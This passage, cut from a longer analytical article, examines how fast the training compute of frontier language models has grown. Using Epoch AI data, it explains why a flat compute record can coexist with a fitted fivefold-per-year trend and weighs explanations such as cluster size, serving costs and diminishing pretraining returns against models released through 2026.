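- standard error of the slope = s ÷ √S
- standard error for one new model at date t = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Adding models makes S larger, so the error in the slope shrinks towards zero, but the error for a new model never falls below s because of the 1 under the square root.

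Epoch AI's results give a rough idea of s. To test each line, Epoch held out a tenth of the models at a time and measured how far they fell from the line fitted to the rest. For notable models the average squared error was 3.27. The units must be squared orders of magnitude, given how widely these models are scattered, so s is about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the errors follow a bell curve, a new notable model has a 90% chance of falling within a factor of about 900 of the line, above or below. The interval for the same group's growth rate is only about 10% either way.

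Frontier models are less scattered. With the AlphaGo systems excluded and the trend line allowed to bend, the average squared error is 0.51, and the same calculation gives a range of about a factor of 15 either way. Even this range is only a rough guide, because the models don't scatter evenly around the line. At the end of 2024, the ten largest models in Epoch AI's later table all lay between 2.1×10^25 and 5.0×10^25 FLOP. That narrow spread gave little indication of the size of the next large model, Grok 3, which was at least seven times larger than any of them.

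The trend line passes through the middle of the frontier models, so the largest run normally sits above it. How far above it sits and when the next record comes both depend on the decisions of individual companies, and the slope of the line contains no information about those decisions.

### Epoch AI's check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

To compare its growth rate with the actual records, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, released in May 2020 with about 3×10^23 FLOP, and calculated how much compute the largest model should have used when GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out. It also fitted growth rates using only models released before GPT-3, which gave 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. The last two rows of predictions in the table use these rates and the same starting point.

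| Growth per year | Prediction for March 2023 (FLOP) | Prediction for December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1×10^25 | 4×10^25 |
| 5× | 3×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| 3.2× (notable models before GPT-3) | 8×10^24 | 2×10^25 |
| 6.9× (frontier models before GPT-3) | 7×10^25 | 3×10^26 |
| **Estimated compute** | **2×10^25 (GPT-4)** | **5×10^25 (Gemini Ultra)** |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the predictions for four and five times a year. The fit is unsurprising, because the data used to estimate those rates already included both models. The rates from before GPT-3 are a fairer test, since someone could have calculated them in 2020. Their predictions also bracket the true values, but the highest is about nine times the lowest for March 2023 and 15 times for December. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted little more than the rough order of magnitude.

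The fit also depends on the starting point. Megatron-Turing NLG held the record in October 2021, and growth of four to five times a year from its training compute would reach only 6×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 used about 2.5 to 3.4 times as much.

The end point matters even more, because the check can pass or fail depending on the month someone runs it. At the end of 2024, lines growing four and five times a year from GPT-3 would have reached 1.8×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP, about four to ten times the training compute of the largest known released model. Seven weeks later xAI released Grok 3, and the record was back between the two lines.

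### The current rate and the missing models

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The central figure is the same as in the 2024 estimate for the largest language models, but the interval is narrower. Even so, three years of growth would multiply compute by 64 at the low end and by 216 at the high end.

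Epoch AI's current dashboard tracks the top five language models instead of the top ten, which should make little difference, judging by the earlier test of cut-offs. The definition of a notable model has changed more. *Inclusion*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation on how models qualify, raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and adds a rule based on cost. A model now qualifies if its training cost at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater. This rule selects models partly by compute, and its threshold can rise over time, so it could make growth among notable models look faster than it was. Epoch AI's latest fit to 428 notable models gives growth of 4.7 times a year, although the figure in the headline above it is 4.4.

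Missing disclosures are a bigger problem. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models, eight had no compute estimate. All eight came from OpenAI or Google, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models without an estimate can't be included in a regression.

The recent end of the line therefore rests on very few models. In Epoch AI's later table, only four models from the first nine months of 2025 ranked among the five largest when announced: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. xAI developed two of the four, and Meta was still training Behemoth when it announced the model.

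Even these estimates are uncertain. The later table puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1×10^26 FLOP, more than three times the 6.4×10^25 in the list of large models, and lowers Grok 3 from 4.6×10^26 to 3.5×10^26. If the higher figure for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI had trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute by about September 2024, and the first flat stretch, measured by training date, ended then, before Grok 3.

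Missing models could make the fitted growth rate too low or too high. If a secret run was larger than Grok 4, the true line is steeper than the fitted one. But a missing model could also be large enough to enter the top five and still fall well below the line, and adding it would make the line flatter. Some of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models might be in this position, since the company has said that most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP. The fifth-largest model in the later table used only 5×10^25 FLOP, so a 2026 model with 8×10^25 could have qualified if nothing larger had filled the remaining places.

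With dozens of models, errors in single estimates have little effect on the fitted growth rate, but errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If the frontier models were spread evenly between January 2020 and November 2026, and every estimate since the start of 2025 were three times too low, correcting those estimates would raise the rate from five to about six times a year. If they were three times too high, correcting them would lower it to about four. A shared threefold error in the recent estimates could therefore move the rate to either end of the published interval.

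## How a flat record and a rising trend can both be correct

In September 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year, although the largest known run, Grok 4, was by then 14 months old. A record that hasn't changed for over a year can be consistent with fivefold growth, because the record changes only when someone trains a bigger model, whereas a fitted trend depends on every model in its group. While the record is unchanged, other developers can keep releasing models larger than their own earlier ones, and those models raise the trend line.

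### An example with ten models

Suppose a group contains ten models, released over four years. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Compute (log₁₀ FLOP) | Record (log₁₀ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| −1.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| −1 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| −0.5 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 0 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 0.4 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| 1.2 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| 1.6 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

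The model released in year 0 uses 20 times as much compute as the one before it. No model released in the next two years uses more, and only the last one uses as much, so the record is flat.

The slope of the fitted line is the sum of (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (t − t̄)², where t is a model's date, y is its log compute, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. Here the average date is 0.1 and the average log compute is 24.44. The two sums are 7.81 and 16.2, so the slope is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3x a year.

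Removing the leader barely changes the fit, with the slope becoming 0.49. This is because the leader's date is close to the middle of the period, where a point moves the whole line up or down without tilting it much. But without the leader, every later model would set a new record, and the flat stretch in the record series would disappear.

The flat stretch does affect the fit, though. A line fitted in year 0 to the first five models would have shown growth of 7.2x a year, and adding the five later models lowers that to 3x. The choice of period matters too. A fit to the six models from year 0 onwards gives only 1.6x a year, because the leader is at the start of the period, where a high point flattens the line. The five later models alone show growth of 4.5x a year.

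### The models that caught up with GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 there were more than 30 such models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which says roughly two new ones appeared each month during 2024. However, about 17 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have 2024 release dates, which is closer to three every two months. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 FLOP but might have been above it.

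Most of these models stayed under the old ceiling. Of the 25 with a compute estimate, 21 are between 1.0×10^25 and 5.0×10^25 FLOP, no higher than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. *Compute-intensive models*, an early-2025 version of Epoch AI's list, has release dates for those that matched or passed GPT-4 before the end of 2024:

| Release | Model (developer) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2.2×10^25 |
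| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0×10^25 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8×10^25 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6×10^25 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1×10^25 |
| August 2024 | Grok 2 (xAI) | 3.0×10^25 |
| August 2024 | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 3.6×10^25 |
| October 2024 | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5×10^25 |

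GPT-4 went from first place to tenth in 19 months, although no model in the table used more than 2.4 times its compute. The exact order isn't reliable, because Epoch AI inferred four of the nine figures from benchmark scores alone. Even so, the field had clearly become more crowded, with eight developers having reached GPT-4's scale, seven of them after the flat stretch began.

The same thing had happened at smaller scales. Rahman and colleagues observed in 2024 that once a first model reached a given amount of compute, others followed at an increasing rate. They counted 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Catching up also gets easier as data centres grow. In December 2025, Lee expected that a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027.

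A rising count above a fixed threshold is therefore poor evidence that the frontier is growing. The count above 10^25 FLOP would have risen in 2024 even if no model had ever used more training compute than GPT-4. In a pessimistic scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, but the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP still rises from about 10 by 2027 to 61 by 2030.

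A threshold that moves with the record is more informative. In the same analysis, Epoch AI counts the notable models released each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and finds a historical median of three. At least 14 models released in 2024 had more than a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute, although some of them may not count as notable. On 16 February 2025, every model on the list was within a factor of ten of the record. Grok 3 raised the record the next day, leaving Gemini Ultra as the only earlier model within that range.

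### How long a record should last

Steady long-run growth is compatible with long waits between records, as long as the steps are big enough. At a growth factor of g a year, a new record k times larger than the last one is back on the trend after T years if g^T = k. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time in years:

T = ln k ÷ ln g

| Size of step | At 4× a year | At 4.5× a year | At 5× a year |
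|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 25× | 2.3 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 100× | 3.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |

So a record 25 times larger than the last can take two years to arrive without any slowdown in the underlying trend. The table below compares the actual waits, by release date, with those given by the formula. It leaves out Grok 4, which is effectively tied with Grok 3.

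| New record | Step over last record | Wait implied by 4.5× a year | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7× | 8 months | 16 months |
| PaLM | 2.9× | 9 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | 8× | 17 months | 11 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2.4× | 7 months | 9 months |
| Grok 3 | 9× | 18 months | 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 2× | 6 months | 19 months |

Up to Grok 3, individual waits ranged from two-thirds to twice the formula's figure, but the differences almost cancelled out. The five steps took 57 months in total, compared with 58 by the formula. The wait for GPT-6 Astra was about three times as long as the formula gives for a step of that size.

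The formula can't predict the size of the next step, so anyone can excuse a delay by promising a bigger jump at the end of it. It is more useful for calculating how large the next record must be to get back on trend after a given delay. At 4.5x a year, the successor to a record that has stood for one year must be 4.5 times larger. After two years it must be 20 times larger, and after three years 91 times.

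### How the end points decide the growth rate

The compute record grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3's release to GPT-4's, and about 5x a year from GPT-4's release to Grok 3's. But from GPT-4's release to the end of December 2024, less than seven weeks before Grok 3's release, it grew only about 1.6x a year. Depending on which of these end dates they chose, someone could argue that growth had collapsed or that it had sped up.

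The two differ because the measurement runs from the top of one step to the end of the next flat stretch. All four rows below cover the same 23 months, to within a day.

| Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4 | Release of Grok 3 | 5.0× |
| Day before GPT-4 | Day before Grok 3 | 4.7× |
| Release of GPT-4 | Day before Grok 3 | 1.6× |
| Day before GPT-4 | Release of Grok 3 | 15× |

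The first two rows treat the start and end of the period the same way, and their results are nearly the same. The third row includes the whole wait for Grok 3 but not the jump that ended it. The fourth includes two jumps but only one wait.

Errors in the compute estimates matter less here than the choice of end date. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP. If the other figures are right, growth was between 1.1x and 2.7x a year up to the end of 2024 and between 3.4x and 8.1x a year up to Grok 3, so the two ranges don't overlap. The second range is probably too wide, because the errors in the GPT-4 and Grok 3 estimates are linked. Epoch AI based its Grok 3 estimate partly on xAI's statement that Grok 3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and it estimated Grok 2's compute partly by comparison with GPT-4. If Grok 3 used only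 3.5×10^26 FLOP, the lower figure in Epoch AI's later table, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 was 4.3x a year.

With so few records, a growth rate mostly reflects which jump falls inside the period, even when both ends are treated alike. From the release of Grok 3 to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the record grew about 1.6x a year. From the day before Grok 3's release to the day before GPT-6 Astra's, it grew about 4.5x a year. The first period includes only the small jump at the end, while the second includes only the large jump at the start.

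Measuring over a longer period makes the growth rate less sensitive to the exact start and end dates. From GPT-3's release to GPT-6 Astra's, a little over six years, the record grew about 3.6x a year. If Google's Meena held the record before GPT-3, with roughly 10^23 FLOP, starting and ending a day earlier gives about 3.9x a year.

Both figures are just below the 4–6x interval around Epoch AI's fitted rate of 5x a year. Part of the gap may come from a difference in dates. A line that starts in January 2020 and rises 5x a year would reach the dashboard's 10,000-fold total in autumn 2025, before most of the second flat stretch. Some of the rest may come from other models catching up. When the other models in the group start far behind the leader and end close to it, the fit is steeper than the record series.

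### How far the record fell below the line

Another way to measure a flat stretch is to draw a line that starts at GPT-4 and rises 4.5x a year, then see how far the record is below it. GPT-4 is a fair starting point because a line drawn from GPT-3 at the same rate passes almost exactly through GPT-4. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the middle of its estimated range.

| Date | Line (FLOP) | Record (FLOP) | Position of record |
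|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023, day before Gemini Ultra | 6.3×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | 3.0× below |
| 6 December 2023 | 6.3×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 | 1.3× below |
| 31 December 2024 | 3.1×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 6.3× below |
| 16 February 2025, day before Grok 3 | 3.8×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 7.6× below |
| 17 February 2025 | 3.8×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 | 1.2× above |
| 2 September 2026, day before GPT-6 Astra | 3.9×10^27 | 5.0×10^26 | 7.7× below |
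| 3 September 2026 | 3.9×10^27 | 9.5×10^26 | 4.1× below |
| 5 December 2026 | 5.7×10^27 | 9.5×10^26 | 6.0× below |

On the day before Grok 3's release, the trend line was 7.6 times as high as the record. It would have been 6.1 times as high with growth of 4x a year, and 9.3 times as high with 5x. Grok 3 closed the whole gap in the first two cases and essentially all of it in the third.

The gap between the record and the trend line was almost the same size before GPT-6 Astra, but the new record closed less than half of it on a logarithmic scale. By early December 2026, the rising trend had erased most of that gain. A flat record and a rising trend were easy to reconcile in early 2025, when a single model put the record back on the line, but are harder to reconcile now because the next record would need about six times GPT-6 Astra's compute to reach the line.

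### When the two would really conflict

Catching up raises the trend only until the followers reach the leader, but a line fitted to all the models can keep rising after that. We can add five more models to the ten invented earlier. All five are at 25.3 and are released between year 2.4 and year 4, so the followers have caught up with the leader and stopped there. A line fitted to all 15 models still rises 2.2x a year, even though the record has been flat for four years. Quoting 2.2x as the current rate would be wrong, because a line fitted to the models from year 2 onwards is flat.

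The largest run is normally above the trend line, but in the 15-model example the line ends at 2.4 times the record. When the line ends above every model in its group, it reflects growth that has already stopped.

At the end of 2024, the ten largest models were all within a factor of 2.4 of each other in training compute, so models below the record had almost no room to grow without breaking it. Another year without a new record would have forced the recent trend down. Grok 3 raised the record and made room for more growth below it, using about 14 times as much compute as the median of those ten models.

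How long that room lasts is easy to calculate. No model can be larger than the record, so a group can't outgrow its own leader indefinitely. If the typical model in the group starts G times below the record and grows g times a year, while the record grows r times a year, the typical model reaches the record after

ln G ÷ ln(g ÷ r) years

With G at 14 and the record growing 1.6x a year, as it did between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, a group growing 5x a year would catch up with the record around the middle of 2027, and a group growing 4x a year would catch up about the start of 2028. By then, either the record has to grow faster or the trend has to slow down.

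It isn't clear that followers are still climbing at that pace. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 in its pessimistic scenario. Known estimates place about five models above that level: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4 (a speculative figure) and GPT-4.5 (only by the later of its two estimates). By comparison, about 21 models were above 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 had been out for as long as Grok 3 has now. Much of the difference could be missing data, because developers have disclosed little about their 2026 models. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

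The record could also be wrong. A calculation published with *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP each. It assumed the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an early version of Mythos, noted that 10^27 roughly matched the prediction from Epoch AI's long-run trend.

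If the calculation had been right, the second flat stretch would have ended before GPT-6 Astra came out. But the calculation was based on the hardware a company could have used, which gives only a rough upper limit on the compute used in any one run. Nesov later guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for the first Claude Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos. If that guess is right, the shared model was still behind the largest run.

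## Judging whether a flat stretch is a pause or a slowdown

After a pause, the next large run returns the record to its old trend line, whereas after a slowdown the record rises at a lower rate and falls further below the line every year. The two look the same while the record is flat, and the best way to tell them apart early is to ask why nobody is training a bigger model. People have offered four explanations for the stretch between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which lead to different predictions.

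| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No developer had a large enough cluster | A big jump soon after the first bigger cluster opens |
| Developers preferred models that were cheap to serve | Smaller models, with larger ones returning as serving hardware improves |
| Larger runs failed or disappointed | Large models that arrive late, or that developers shelve or soon replace |
| Returns to pretraining had fallen | Small steps or none, even when bigger clusters are available |

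### Too few chips in one place

A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. In late 2024, Nesov explained the flat stretch by the size of the available clusters. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly 20,000 A100s, and a rival that lacked a cluster of that size, or experience training such a model on one, couldn't quickly match it. Meta later passed GPT-4's compute with 16,000 of the faster H100s. But until 2024, probably no cluster had more than about 30,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100s yield 1.3×10^26 FLOP in four months, six times GPT-4's total.

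Clusters of about 100,000 H100s appeared during 2024, including Microsoft's in Arizona and xAI's in Memphis. Each cost around $5 billion and could complete a run of 4×10^26 FLOP in four months. Nesov expected models of 2×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP to follow in 2025, and Grok 3 fell within that range. Epoch AI dates xAI's first 100,000 H100s to 2 September 2024 in its data on the largest data centres, and xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 about four months later, which is consistent with a four-month run.

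But the shortage doesn't explain everything. In mid-2024, a line rising 4.5x a year from GPT-4 stood at about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, only a little above what 30,000 H100s could do in four months. A developer that gave such a cluster to one run could almost have kept up with the trend, yet the largest released model had used 5×10^25. OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5 at the time. Whether that run came near the limit depends on which of its two compute estimates is right.

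### Smaller models that were cheaper to serve

Chips that are serving a model, which means running it to answer users' requests, can't train a new one at the same time. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that leading models had shrunk by close to a factor of ten since GPT-4, from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 to about 200 billion for GPT-4o and about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

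The evidence that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 was mostly its price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with about 55 at most for GPT-4 Turbo. A model as large as GPT-4 could hardly have run that fast at that price. Erdil warned that the estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even 400 billion would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's size.

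Erdil gave four reasons for the change:

- Demand surged after ChatGPT, so serving costs began to matter more than training costs. It then paid to train a smaller model on more text, or to have it imitate a larger one.
- New research on scaling, known as the Chinchilla laws, showed that developers had been using too many parameters for the amount of text.
- Reasoning models write many hidden tokens for each one that the user sees, which makes speed more valuable.
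- Developers started to train on synthetic data, which takes a lot of compute to generate but adds no parameters.

None of these reasons requires a smaller training run. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it rises if a developer cuts the parameters (N) but raises the training tokens (D) by a larger factor. GPT-4o had perhaps a ninth of GPT-4's parameters, but its estimated training compute is 1.8 times as high. Total size is also a poor guide to compute per token. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that GPT-4 uses roughly one in eight of its parameters for each token, or about 225 billion. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so it needs more compute per token than GPT-4 despite being less than a quarter of the size.

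The preference for small models therefore explains falling model size much better than flat compute. It could still have delayed larger runs, because a developer has little reason to train a model it can't afford to serve. Nesov, in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, ties this to memory. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers hold 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while its newer 72-chip racks hold 14 to 20. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes one byte, so a model of GPT-4's size wouldn't fit on one older server. Nesov predicted that OpenAI would keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of the new racks, in mid to late 2026.

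GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, as this account would suggest, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* disputes the account, pointing out that Microsoft's cloud already had more Blackwell chips than chips of the older generation by the third quarter of 2025. If so, OpenAI could have designed GPT-5 for the newer hardware. Guesses at GPT-5's size in the same discussion range from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters, so nobody can yet score Erdil's forecast of an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4.

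### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

In autumn 2024, the press declared that scaling was dead. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts the argument that companies were reportedly no longer getting enough out of larger pretraining runs to keep paying for them. Lohn had suggested in 2023 that diminishing returns were holding companies back. GPT-4.5 seemed to support the claim when it came out in February 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

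That comparison is weak evidence about the returns to pretraining, because the two models also differed in their training methods. It also comes too late to explain most of the flat stretch. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, 21 months after it finished GPT-4, so disappointment with the model can't have discouraged larger runs before then. An earlier failed run inside a lab could have, but none is publicly known.

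xAI's experience with Grok 4 is open to the same two readings. The model had more pretraining than any before it, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Lohn told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with money where rivals had worked on better algorithms. If that is right, pretraining still paid, but xAI got less out of each unit of compute.

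A shortage of text is another possible reason for falling returns, and here the numbers are clearer. Nesov estimated that at least 50 trillion tokens of web text were of some use, and that a developer could repeat them five times with little loss, which gives 250 trillion. At 60 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 4 trillion parameters, which would take 6 × 4.2×10^12 × 2.5×10^14, or about 6×10^27 FLOP. The record at the end of 2024 was more than 100 times lower, so running out of text can't have caused the first flat stretch. It could matter later in the decade. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028 with 4.5 times less data than it needs.

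Several people replied to the headlines. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was only on hold while reasoning still offered cheaper gains. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, said people were giving up on pretraining before the new data centres had opened, and that it takes time to build enough hardware for 100 times GPT-4's compute.

You's reply was based on OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. By You's estimate, the run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. If 44% of the company's compute went to users, as one estimate suggests, about 6% would have been left for all its experiments. You's other argument was that the old pace of GPT releases was unsustainable. Releasing a model 100 times larger every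 two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Releasing one every three years requires growth of about 4.6x a year, which is close to the long-run trend.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

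Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling post-training adds $4 million and tripling pretraining adds $400 million, so post-training was 100 times cheaper for at least the same gain. Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could match the older model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, although the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark.

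This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's decision not to apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself to a lack of time. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and OpenAI also needed high-quality training tasks that it didn't yet have. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

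OpenAI's final training run shrank while its total spending on compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A flat record therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investment is falling.

Developers couldn't keep getting these gains with so little extra compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute catches up with it in eight months, and from then on tripling it adds substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that shortages of data or training tasks might be harder to overcome than it assumed.

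### The forecasts against what happened

Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was right. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also avoided GPT-4.5's poor reception, since it went straight to the top of Epoch AI's capability index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

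Epoch AI's broader expectation, a return to the old growth rate, is harder to judge because the result depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is used. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 times the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 and 4.5 times the higher one, so OpenAI's largest run grew either 5.9x or 2.7x a year over the 18 months between the releases. Measuring from GPT-4 instead avoids this problem and gives 3.0x a year, well below trend, over three and a half years that include both the wait and the recovery.

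You estimated in 2025 that nobody would complete another pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. (xAI may already have completed one, though Transformer calls that claim dubious.) As of December 2026 that forecast still holds, but GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is so close to 10^27 FLOP that an error of about 10% would overturn it. The early estimates for Claude Mythos would also have overturned it, but Nesov's later guess is far lower.

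Nesov correctly expected large models in 2025, but Nesov's forecast for 2026 was much too high. It had the next generation of clusters producing models of 5×10^27 FLOP that year, about five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the error came from overestimating the hardware. Nesov thought Microsoft might build a system in 2025 that linked 500,000 or more of Nvidia's B200 chips, equal to about 1.25 million H100s. The largest single data centre at the end of that year had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s.

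### Comparing the record with the largest data centre

The cluster explanation can be checked directly by calculating the largest training run that the largest data centre could have done and comparing it with the record. The figures in the table are for a four-month run using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, with six months allowed for training and release. The first row uses Nesov's estimate of the largest cluster and the others use Epoch AI's data. An H100 equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100's peak speed.

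| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents | Possible run (FLOP) | Record six months later (FLOP) | Possible run ÷ record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Unnamed | 30,000 | 1.3×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.5 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 4.2×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 | 0.9 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 8.4×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 1.7 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 1.3×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 2.5 |
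| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 2.0×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 4.0 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 3.2×10^27 | 9.5×10^26 | 3.4 |

A ratio near one means the record was about as large as the hardware allowed. xAI used essentially everything it had for Grok 3. After that, the largest site kept growing while the record stayed flat, so a lack of big data centres doesn't explain the second flat stretch well. The ratios are rough, because data centres also serve users and a company may not connect a whole site for one run. Epoch AI expects its size estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true size about 80% of the time.

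Who controls the hardware also matters. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and by March 2026 the site had the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, so the size of its largest site can't have kept them small.

OpenAI's record looks much closer to a hardware limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. (The article's text says "server racks", which would mean 7.2 million GPUs.) Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the run used the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists the same capacity for Stargate's Abilene site from late December 2025 until the following May. Using the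 whole site at 40% utilisation, OpenAI would have needed about 110 days to reach 9.5×10^26 FLOP. This match is weaker evidence if whoever estimated the run's compute started from the same GPU count.

Hardware caused only part of the delay between training and release. Axios reports that OpenAI also slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks.

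Since August 2024, the record for the largest data centre has grown 3.3x a year, doubling about every seven months. The fit has only ten points, and when Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. Growth of 3.3x a year is too slow to support fivefold annual growth in training runs by itself. Developers would also have to run their chips for longer, use a larger share of each site or connect several sites.

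The record for the largest data centre is also about to go flat. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and expects nothing meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expects the record to return to trend by early 2028, when two much bigger sites should open. A flat training record in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, especially if the flat stretch ended soon after those sites opened.

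OpenAI could still do a larger run before then. Huang said 400,000 GPUs would come next, four times as many as for GPT-6 Astra. A run as long as Astra's on all of them would use about 3.8×10^27 FLOP. That would be a large step, but still below the trend line from GPT-4, which had already passed 5.7×10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

### What the labs say they chose

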